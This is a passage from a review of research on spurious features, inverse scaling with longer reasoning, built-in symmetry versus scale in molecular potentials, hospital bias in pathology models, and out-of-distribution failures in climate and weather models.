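On the original images, all 15 models did worse than random guessing, and size had no consistent effect. The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model did slightly better. The 6-point difference between the Llama models is only eight of the 124 questions. On the generated images, GPT-4o did twice as well as its smaller version, and the two Qwen models did equally well.

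The way the researchers selected the questions exaggerates the failure. GPT-4o had already answered every original question wrongly, so its score of 15.3 percent is a poor measure of how often it makes such mistakes. Taori and colleagues had seen the same effect in ImageNet-A, a test made only of images that one network had misclassified. Models slightly better than that network gained at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for each point on ImageNet. The generated images are a fairer test, on which the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5 percent, compared with 82.0 percent on ordinary questions. The newest models in the comparison date from the spring of 2025, and later ones may do better.

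Yang and colleagues also tried giving the models more information, through a written warning and through training. Warning GPT-4o that the image might contain misleading features raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1 to 41.9 percent, while asking it to reason step by step raised it only to 25.0 percent. Training on generated images had a larger effect. On patterns absent from this training, the smaller Llama model rose from 41.6 to 80.0 percent and the smaller Qwen model from 35.2 to 78.4 percent.

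If models can learn to resist spurious features in general, developers do not need to identify each one beforehand. But the same training lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.4 to 56.8 percent for Llama and from 81.2 to 67.2 percent for Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts for some of their normal accuracy. The models may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was wrong in every training example. Mixing ordinary questions into the training made the drop smaller but also reduced the gain on misleading images, leaving Llama at 71.2 percent on those images and 64.7 percent on ordinary questions.

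### Longer reasoning before an answer

Developers can also scale the computation that a trained model uses for each answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and longer reasoning usually improves their results. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes the results worse. One task was to predict a student's grade from factors such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Hours of study correlated with the real grades at 0.73, and the other factors were much less informative.

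Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, made mostly sensible predictions of students' grades when it answered immediately. As the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its predictions depended less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress, and its error increased. Both accounts of what affects grades are plausible. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to consider other explanations, but the question contained no evidence about which one fitted these students.

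Error also increased with longer reasoning for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini, but it decreased for the open model Qwen3-32B and showed no clear trend for Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini or o3. When the models decided for themselves how long to reason, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got clearly worse as they reasoned longer. The effects of longer reasoning also differ from those of model size. Gema and colleagues tested a set of older tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and found that longer reasoning did little harm there.

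A few worked examples largely corrected the predictions. When the prompt included the habits and real grades of 8 or 16 other students, every model's error fell, and for almost all of them the length of the reasoning no longer made much difference. With 16 examples, Claude Opus 4's predictions followed hours of study closely at every reasoning length. Judging by its written reasoning, it looked for the students whose habits were most like the new student's and based its prediction on their grades.

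## Contests between built-in structure and scale

Sometimes researchers know a fact about every correct answer before they collect any data. Suppose someone turns a water molecule upside down. Its energy stays the same, because the distances between its atoms haven't changed. The force on each atom keeps its strength, but its direction turns with the molecule. The energy is therefore invariant under rotation, and the forces are equivariant. If x lists the positions of the atoms, R is a rotation, E is the energy and F gives the forces, then

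$$E(Rx) = E(x), \qquad F(Rx) = R\,F(x)$$

Chemists can calculate energies and forces with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, but the computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons. They therefore train neural networks, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, on the results and use the networks as a fast substitute. Researchers disagree about whether to build symmetry into these networks or let them learn it.

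### Three ways to supply a symmetry

A designer can build the symmetry into the architecture. The simplest networks of this kind receive only the distances and angles between atoms, which rotation does not change. More complex ones also pass vectors and other geometric objects between layers, using operations that ensure these rotate with the molecule. Both kinds obey the symmetry for any molecule, even before training.

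Alternatively, a developer can train an unconstrained network on randomly rotated copies of the molecules, or add a penalty to the loss when its outputs for a molecule and a rotated copy don't correspond. Both methods enforce the symmetry only approximately, but they work with general-purpose networks such as transformers, which run efficiently on current hardware.

Ordinary data can reveal a symmetry, unlike the intended meaning of a label. If the molecules in a collection lie in all orientations, a network that gives different energies for two orientations of the same molecule must be wrong about at least one, which worsens its held-out score. More examples from the same source therefore add evidence for the symmetry. Comparisons between equivariant and ordinary networks mostly measure how much extra data and computation a developer needs when the symmetry isn't built in. They don't test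 whether scale can resolve an exact tie, such as the one between shape and scenery in the bird photographs.

### Predicting how objects collide

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared a standard transformer with a network of similar design that was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in position. Each network had to predict the next positions of rigid objects in simulated collisions from their positions at two earlier moments.

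Brehmer and colleagues trained both with budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and enough data that they rarely had to repeat any. For a budget of C operations, they estimated the lowest achievable loss as

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary one's at every budget. At an exponent of 0.268, halving the loss takes about 13 times as much computation, so the ordinary transformer needs far more computation to reach the same loss. If the two formulas held indefinitely, it would catch up at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. But the uncertainty ranges of the exponents overlap, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would ever close.

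The thirteenfold figure measures operations, not training time. Two models with the same operation count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently. Much of its advantage could therefore disappear in practice unless engineers improve the software.

The researchers then fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct examples. With fewer examples, the ordinary transformer fell further behind the equivariant one. Training on rotated copies closed this gap when the data were repeated thousands of times, since each pass could show a scene in a new orientation. When the dataset was large enough that training used each example only once, rotated copies made no difference and the equivariant transformer still performed better.

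Even the ordinary transformer had some built-in knowledge of the task. Both networks ignored the order in which the pieces of a scene were listed, and half of their attention was restricted to pieces of the same object. Both moved each object as a rigid whole, which had substantially improved accuracy in early tests. The contest therefore measured the value of adding one more piece of knowledge to the several that both networks already had.

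### Four networks and 34 million molecules

In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, equivariance helped by a roughly constant factor. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the benefit grew with scale. They trained each neural-network potential in a single pass over 34 million electrically neutral molecules from Open Molecules 2025, a large public collection of quantum-mechanical calculations.

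Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared four message-passing networks, in which atoms repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours. One had no constraint for rotation. EGNN used vectors that rotate with the molecule, GemNet-OC used distances and angles involving up to four atoms at once, and eSEN used more complex geometric objects that can describe finer directional detail. They left out plain transformers because training became unstable as the models grew.

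For each architecture, they fitted the law

$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of atoms in the training data. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, which they found to be about zero. If the network is large enough that data are the bottleneck, the last term dominates, and ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−β). The table also shows the effect of ten times as much computation, divided as well as possible between a larger network and more data.

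| Network | Data exponent β | Error left after 10 times the data | Error left after 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 49% | 72% |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 41% | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 32% | 56% |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 18% | 40% |

To halve its error, the unconstrained network needs about nine times as much data, while eSEN needs two and a half times as much. A hundredfold increase in data would leave 24 percent of the unconstrained network's error but only 3 percent of eSEN's. Because the exponents differ, the extra data needed when structure is left out grows with the accuracy a developer wants. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in hours of training time, so slower hardware use does not explain the result.

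However, the networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC works only with quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, yet it scaled better than EGNN, perhaps because its messages combine information from more atoms. Versions of eSEN have fewer other differences between them, and their error fell faster with added computation when they could use more complex geometric objects. The experiments were also small by industrial standards, since every model had to fit on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

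Training on rotated copies of the molecules did not change the unconstrained network's exponent. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1 percent of the molecules for 100 passes, the unconstrained network began to overfit. Adding rotated copies stopped the overfitting and restored the rate of improvement the network had shown with fresh data, but eSEN's lead kept growing.

A symmetry penalty did not provide the benefits of an equivariant architecture either. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added the unconstrained network's average error on five rotated copies of each molecule to its loss, which is close to another form of augmentation. The scaling exponent improved slightly for data, got worse for parameters, and did not change for computation. Because each molecule took about six times as much computation, the network did worse for a given compute budget. In their formula, a lower parameter exponent means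 that adding parameters reduces the error more slowly, although they suggest it means larger models benefit more from the penalty. They tried only this simple penalty and note that others might scale differently.

### Transformers that learn molecular structure

Two other papers from October 2025 used the same public collection and reported results more favourable to ordinary transformers. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on 4 million molecules. Its input was each atom's type and coordinates and the molecule's overall charge and spin, with no separate information about which atoms were neighbours. Most potentials, by contrast, connect each atom only to others within a fixed distance.

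To see what the model had learned, Kreiman and colleagues examined its attention, the weight it gives to one atom when updating its description of another. In the early layers, attention fell roughly with the square of the distance, as electrostatic forces do. It dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), the range in which engineers usually set the cutoff by hand. In later layers, isolated atoms drew on information from further away than tightly packed ones did, which a fixed cutoff does not allow.

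In a separate test, they replaced the real energies with artificial ones that followed a known power of distance. The transformer's attention came closer to that power as they increased the data and model size. This is good evidence that scale can uncover structure that designers normally build in, at least when the labels depend on it.

Despite the paper's title, the transformer received one piece of physical knowledge, because Kreiman and colleagues trained it on randomly rotated molecules. When they rotated a molecule after training, the predicted forces turned with it almost exactly. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and correctly rotated forces was above 0.99, where 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees.

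Kreiman and colleagues compared the transformer's accuracy with that of a small eSEN network trained on the same molecules with a similar amount of computation. The transformer's average energy error was 118 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), compared with 130 for eSEN. Its force error was 41 percent higher than eSEN's, at 18.4 meV per ångström against 13.0, though Kreiman and colleagues describe the results as a match. The transformer was faster despite having more than a hundred times as many parameters, taking 17 milliseconds for a system of 100 atoms where eSEN took 26.

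Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, used a different kind of symmetry penalty. Alongside a transformer, they trained a small network to predict how rotating a molecule would change the transformer's internal description of it. The penalty was the difference between that prediction and the transformer's actual description of the rotated molecule.

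With 1 million training molecules, this transformer had a force error of 255 meV per ångström, compared with 600 for one trained on rotated copies. With 4 million, the force errors were 147 and 180, and the energy errors were nearly equal. The advantage shrank as the data grew, as one would expect if the built-in knowledge can also be learned from data. Each run made only five passes through the data. Larger transformers trained on rotated copies did much worse than the small one, which suggests that their training went badly.

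Elhag and colleagues then added features that describe the distances between atoms and trained three sizes of their transformer for 80 passes over the training data. The largest had a lower energy error per atom than two small versions of eSEN. But its force error was 14.7, higher than the 6.8 to 13.0 of the five networks with built-in symmetry in the comparison.

### Whether these results conflict

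The results on molecules are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Kreiman and colleagues and Elhag and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn the symmetry well enough to make useful predictions. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured how fast errors fall as training grows. A comparison with eSEN at one training budget can't show that rate. Their unconstrained network was not a transformer, so its scaling exponent of 0.31 may not apply to transformers.

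The training data also differed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used 34 million molecules once each, whereas the transformers were trained on 4 million molecules many times. Rotated copies can help more when data is repeated. Even so, in both transformer papers, the networks with built-in symmetry more accurately predicted forces, which simulations use to move atoms. The transformers' best results were for energy and speed.

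The disagreement between Brehmer and colleagues and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh is harder to explain. Brehmer and colleagues found similar scaling exponents for computation with and without equivariance, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found exponents that differed by almost a factor of three. Adding parameters reduced the error faster for the ordinary network in Brehmer and colleagues' collision experiments, but faster for the equivariant networks in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecular experiments. The tasks differed, and Brehmer and colleagues matched their two designs more closely. In August 2026, the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* still called for more systematic side-by-side comparisons of built-in symmetry and augmentation.

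### Later work on atoms and materials

Research in 2026 has narrowed the practical differences between unconstrained and equivariant networks. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that unconstrained networks trained on large, diverse datasets matched the best equivariant ones in accuracy. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, developed equivariant networks that need far less compute to train on very large datasets and are among the fastest to run. Speed is therefore no longer a decisive argument for leaving out the symmetry.

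*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between building in equivariance and learning it an ongoing debate. It notes that equivariance usually adds parameters, and that its efficiency gains often disappear when researchers allow for this. The paper also describes a case in which careful selection of training data made up for having far less of it. Potentials trained on about 400,000 chosen structures matched or beat potentials trained on a dataset 250 times larger.

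Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, examined the choice of examples directly. They trained an invariant, an equivariant and an unconstrained network on 10,000 to 1.16 million structures, mostly of crystalline materials, and compared ten ways of selecting the smaller training sets. Each network's scaling exponent varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 across selection methods. The highest and lowest data exponents in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments differed by a factor of 2.4, which is not much larger, although the two studies measured different losses.

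The selection method could change which network did better. The equivariant network usually beat the invariant one. But it did worse with 10,000 structures selected to balance element combinations or chemical formulas, even though researchers expect built-in symmetry to help most with small datasets.

No selection method consistently beat random selection on held-out structures from the same pool, but balancing the formulas clearly helped on a separate dataset with a different mix of chemistry. The closer a training set's chemistry was to the test set's, the better the network tended to do relative to random selection, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.89. A single scaling exponent is therefore a poor guide to how a potential will improve on the materials a particular chemist cares about.

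Keane and colleagues also found that energy errors fell faster than force errors as the data grew, for all three networks. Comparisons based on energy alone can therefore overstate the benefit of scale, which is a reason for caution about the transformers' good energy results.

### Earlier contests over images and proteins

Convolutional networks have a built-in symmetry, so moving a bird to the left in an image also moves the network's response to the left. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and has to learn most such regularities from data. It was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, but it matched or beat the best of them when pretrained on 300 million images.

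Later results complicated the view, held by many people, that this was an example of the bitter lesson. Within months, researchers at Facebook trained competitive vision transformers on ImageNet alone, using heavy data augmentation and a convolutional network as a teacher. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and found that they matched vision transformers given similar computation. With enough scale, models could reach high accuracy without convolution, but using it did not put them at a disadvantage.

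AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, moved away from built-in symmetry. In AlphaFold 2, the part that positioned the atoms treated a protein the same way whatever its orientation, a property called equivariance. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, replaced this part with a general-purpose network that works directly on atomic coordinates and trains on randomly rotated copies of protein structures. Brehmer and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3 as an influential case in which developers found no benefit from equivariance.

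The two versions of AlphaFold are not a controlled comparison, because AlphaFold 3 also predicts structures that include DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it generates them by a different method. It still uses other biological knowledge, such as comparisons with the sequences of related proteins, and its developers still supplied the symmetry through the rotated copies. Accuracy scores alone also do not show whether the predicted structures are physically plausible.

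### Gaps in the data that a larger network cannot fill

Some of the same tasks contain ambiguities that their data cannot resolve. In Brehmer and colleagues' simulations, the physics is symmetric only if the direction of gravity rotates with the scene. If gravity points down in every recorded collision, an ordinary transformer trained without rotated copies gets no evidence about sideways gravity, and more recordings of the same kind won't provide any. Building in the symmetry determines what the network predicts when gravity points sideways, but the loss on ordinary collisions doesn't measure those predictions.

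Rotational symmetry does not determine how stiff a material is. Creed and colleagues describe potentials trained mainly on structures near equilibrium, where atoms sit close to their resting positions. These potentials underestimate how sharply the energy rises when atoms move far from those positions, which leads to errors about defects and vibrations. A new kind of dataset, OMat24, corrected the problem by including many distorted, high-energy structures.

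In other cases, the input lacks the necessary information. Two materials can have the same atoms in the same positions but different magnetic states, and therefore different energies. The networks that Keane and colleagues tested receive no information about magnetism, so each must predict the same energy for both materials. Keane and colleagues suggest that this may limit the accuracy of the networks' energy predictions. If so, neither a larger network nor more training structures without magnetic information would remove the limit. Other researchers have improved energy predictions by including magnetic information in training.

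## Tests in medicine, climate science and structural biology

Physicists know that magnetism affects a material's energy, so they can see what a network without magnetic information lacks. Listing what is missing from a hospital's images or from forty years of weather records is much harder, but people want to use models in new hospitals and warmer climates. Tests in these fields involve changes that nobody designed, and mistakes can affect a patient's diagnosis or how much warning people get before a storm.

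The results are also harder to interpret than those of experiments with planted ambiguity. A new hospital may differ from the old ones in its patients, stains and scanner at once. If a single model fails there, two rules may have fit the training data equally well, or the new images may contain something absent from every training image. Comparing retrained copies, as researchers did for Camelyon17 and for eye scans, can help distinguish these two causes.

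### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which are stained to make the cells visible and often scanned. Laboratories cut, stain and scan differently, so each hospital's images have a recognisable look. Developers now train large pathology foundation models on unlabelled slides, sometimes millions of them. A model turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, and other developers train simple classifiers on those numbers, for example to detect tumours.

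Training on unlabelled slides rewards a model for capturing any pattern that recurs, whether or not it matters, and the shade of pink in a laboratory's stain can recur as reliably as the shape of a cell. This becomes dangerous when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis. If one hospital supplies mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue, a classifier can fit the labels using either the tissue or the stain.

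de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten models represented the hospital. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 patches that each model represented as most similar to a given patch. Their robustness index was the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the 0.84 of its predecessor Phikon, although it had over three times as many parameters and had trained on over ten times as many patches.

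Another analysis covered the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. When the classifier chose the wrong cancer type using Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest neighbours responsible for the error came from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The figure would have been 20 percent if the centre had made no difference.

De Jong then joined a larger group that built PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It covers 20 models, 34 medical centres and 28 types of tissue or cancer. Its robustness index uses only the neighbours for which tissue and hospital conflict:

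$$\text{index} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same biology but come from another hospital, and OS is the number that have different biology but come from the same hospital. An index of 0.5 means the two are equally common. On the Camelyon images of lymph nodes, Phikon-v2 scored 0.019, so neighbours that matched only in hospital outnumbered those that matched only in biology by about 50 to 1.

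All 20 models had weaknesses. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop PathoROB, simple classifiers could tell from the models' output which hospital a patch came from, with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

A model that recognises the source of an image can still learn useful biology. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) compared seven models on grading prostate cancer. HistoEncoder, a small model trained only on prostate tissue, was the most accurate on unfamiliar slides, at 59.7 percent, but its output also identified the individual slide most reliably. The test used only nine slides, all from one institution, so it provides little evidence about differences between hospitals.

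### Whether larger pathology models are more robust

BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best on PathoROB, as did models trained on images paired with text. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in the PathoROB study, where scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. This correlation supports the case for scale but leaves about half of the variation in robustness unexplained. The models also differed in their training methods and in the hospitals that supplied their slides.

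Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, isolated one possible cause, the scanner, by scanning the same 384 breast-cancer slides on five devices. Among 14 models, robustness did not simply increase with the amount of data, the number of parameters or the release date. Models trained on images with text were again more robust, though they were not among the most accurate at the clinical tasks.

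The classifiers ranked patients by risk about equally well on every scanner, but the probabilities they gave changed from scanner to scanner, which a test of the ranking alone would not detect. A hospital that acts on any probability above 50 percent could therefore treat the same patient differently after buying a new scanner.

Pathology training can even make the hospital more prominent. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that the PathoROB index ignores any patch whose nearest neighbours include no conflicts between tissue and hospital. On Camelyon, this left only 10 to 46 percent of patches, depending on the model. They instead searched outward from each patch for the five nearest examples of each kind and compared their distances:

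$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

Here d is the average distance to the five examples. The margin is positive if the patch is closer to the same tissue from other hospitals than to different tissue from its own hospital. The share of Camelyon patches without a positive margin ranged from 9 percent for GenBio-PathFM to 99 percent for Hibou-L. DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it was slightly worse at recognising tumours.

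Grisi and colleagues also trained classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis until one determined the other. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. At hospitals not in the training data, the correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.85, because models can also fail there for other reasons.

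The best evidence for scale is Atlas 2, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 5.5 million slides (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, *Atlas 2*, 2026). Its PathoROB index averaged 0.93 across three datasets, compared with 0.85 for the earlier Atlas model. But the developers changed the training recipe as well as the scale, and the slides covered many stains and scanners. They also trained versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters to imitate the large one, and both were more robust than the competing models. A model therefore doesn't need billions of parameters to hold a robust representation, although these small models learned theirs from a large one. Aignostics, the company that developed Atlas 2, also helped to create PathoROB, so its developers knew the weakness that PathoROB measures well.

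### Training a model to ignore the laboratory

Developers can also train a model directly to ignore which laboratory produced a slide. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) does this with a public set of 91 slide images, one for each combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. The images show closely matching sections of the same 46 human tissues. Training used 50 of the combinations and rewarded each model for giving similar descriptions to the same spot under different conditions and different descriptions to different spots. The number of parameters adjusted was less than 5 percent of the number in the original model, and the best versions came after 100 to 200 steps.

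The table compares six of the seven models they tried, with approximate numbers of slides used in the original training.

| Model | Slides in original training | PathoROB index before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 0.82 | 0.89 |
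| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Before the extra training, models trained on more slides tended to score higher. Afterwards, Midnight-12k did as well as Virchow2, which had trained on about 250 times as many slides. The 91 images contained little new biology, but they showed which images should count as alike, which the original collections did not.

The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so the final indices may be somewhat too high. But all seven models also improved on average at predicting gene activity and on a separate set of slide classification tasks. Several became less well calibrated on another benchmark, which matters because changing scanners can already distort the probabilities models predict.

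In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with ten models, raising the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. None of the five hospitals in the Camelyon test had supplied data for this extra training. Their version of Midnight-12k reached 0.92, almost the same as Atlas 2, but the original Phikon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24 on Camelyon. Filiot and colleagues have not published the details of their method.

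Corrections that leave the foundation model unchanged can also help. BIFOLD reports that such corrections substantially reduced, but did not eliminate, errors caused by differences between hospitals on PathoROB. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of rare soft-tissue tumours, several foundation models performed well on new stains and scanners, especially when the researchers added a few slides with varied staining to the classifier's training data.

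All these remedies require someone to identify the nuisance factor. Grisi and colleagues can calculate their margin only for a labelled factor, such as the hospital, and that label combines differences in equipment, chemicals and patients. Pairing scans of the same tissue teaches a model to ignore differences between scanners, but not unrecorded differences between patients.

### Clouds in a warmer climate

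Climate scientists usually know which condition will change, but they have no observations of a future climate. They also have to approximate clouds, which are often smaller than the grid cells of a climate model. They can run a detailed simulation of clouds and train a network to predict the clouds' effects from average conditions in each column of air. If the training data cover only the present climate, they do not determine what the network will predict in a warmer one.

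Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, tested this on a simulated planet covered by ocean. They trained networks to predict heating and moistening at each height in a climate with a surface 4 degrees Celsius cooler than in a reference climate, then tested them in one with a surface 4 degrees warmer than the reference.

Beucler and colleagues rewrote three inputs so that their usual ranges would change little with warming:

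- They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, which is the amount present divided by the most the air can hold. That maximum rises by about 7 percent per degree, so warm air can contain far more vapour than any air in the cold simulation, whereas relative humidity stays mostly between 0 and 1.
- They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of air rising from near the surface, which indicates how readily storm clouds will form.
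- They rescaled the heat carried from the surface by evaporation, using how far the air near the surface was from saturation. The result depends mainly on the wind, which changes less with warming.

The table gives the mean squared error of models trained in the cold climate. The last column is for an equally cold planet with continents and seasons. "Regularised" networks used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales its inputs.

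| Model | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Regularised network, original inputs | 205 | 3,225 | 258 |
| Network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Regularised network, rewritten inputs | 198 | 483 | 224 |

The networks with original and rewritten inputs had nearly equal errors in the cold climate, 172 and 169, but in the warm climate the error was five times as large with the original inputs as with the rewritten ones. This is unusually clear evidence of underspecification, because training on the same cold simulation could also produce a rule that worked after warming. The network with rewritten inputs had an error of 422 in the warm climate, not far above the 362 of a network trained there directly. Further training in the cold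 climate increased the original network's errors in the warm climate.

On the planet with continents, general-purpose regularisation reduced the original network's error from 1,098 to 258, a larger reduction than rewriting the inputs with physical knowledge achieved. Combining the two worked best. But the same regularisation increased the original network's error in the warm climate, and a developer could not have foreseen this from the cold data.

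Even when Beucler and colleagues trained on both the cold and warm climates, networks with rewritten inputs had lower errors in about 95 percent of comparisons, and the advantage was most consistent when training data was plentiful. These networks were small, though, and a much larger one might benefit less from rewritten inputs. The researchers had also used simulations of the reference climate to rank possible changes to the inputs, so they had some evidence about warming beyond the cold training data. They did not test the networks inside a running climate model, where errors can build up.

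Some networks work well in a warmer simulated climate without such changes. Beucler and colleagues cite two, one that predicted the effects of small ocean currents and another that classified thunderstorms. Both relied heavily on velocities, which changed only slightly with warming.

NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, combines equations for large-scale air movement with a network that learns the remaining processes from past weather. When given observed sea temperatures, it tracked global temperature over several decades. It also responded plausibly when the researchers warmed the sea surface by 1 or 2 degrees, but its simulated climate drifted at 4 degrees. The researchers concluded that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. The built-in equations constrain how air moves, but the effects of clouds still come from the learned part.

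### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather models face a similar problem with storms that are possible but absent from the historical record. To recreate this situation, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global records from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. For other versions, these storms were removed only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific.

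All versions forecast global weather about equally well. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, so it had not learned from weaker storms how a much stronger one would develop. The versions trained without strong cyclones from one ocean had some skill at forecasting them there. They had apparently applied what they learned from storms elsewhere, although their inputs indicated the region.

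These results support using broader data rather than more data of the same kind. More years of weak storms might not have helped, but strong storms from another ocean did, without anyone adding an equation for cyclones. The results don't establish that the weak storms fit two learnable rules equally well, since a lack of strong storms in the training data would explain the failure just as well. Forecasters face the same danger either way, because the failure didn't show up in the model's overall accuracy.

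*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 cyclones. The two models adapted for daily forecasting beat the main European physics-based system, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than across the whole world. This is strong evidence that AI forecasts of dangerous weather can be useful. But these models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success does not contradict Sun and colleagues' result.

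The models were trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather whose coarse grid tends to understate the strongest winds. Developers then trained two of them further on more detailed data, but those two still predicted a range of storm intensities close to ERA5's.

Good average results can hide failures on rare events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models also forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than AI models. Physics-based models make errors too, but their equations still apply when a temperature exceeds every previous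 record.

### Where a drug molecule binds

In drug discovery, chemists want to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, will fit into a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, the version that dropped built-in rotational symmetry, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position on a standard benchmark, and 93.2 percent when researchers specified the pocket where the ligand binds. The paper also notes concerns that test cases may resemble the training data too closely.

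A model could reach such scores by learning how charges, shapes and chemical bonds hold a ligand in place, or by recognising the protein's family and placing the ligand where similar ligands usually bind. Related proteins tend to have similar pockets, so both methods often give the same answer.

Masters and colleagues separated the two in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025). They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on proteins whose binding sites they had altered on the computer. In one test, they replaced the amino acids around the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts that held the ligand. In another, they replaced them with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill much of the pocket. They also changed chemical groups on the ligands.

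The models often kept the ligand in or near its original position, even where charges would repel it or atoms had too little room. They sometimes moved it partway out, so they had not simply memorised one answer. Masters and colleagues concluded that the models could only partly adapt to such changes.

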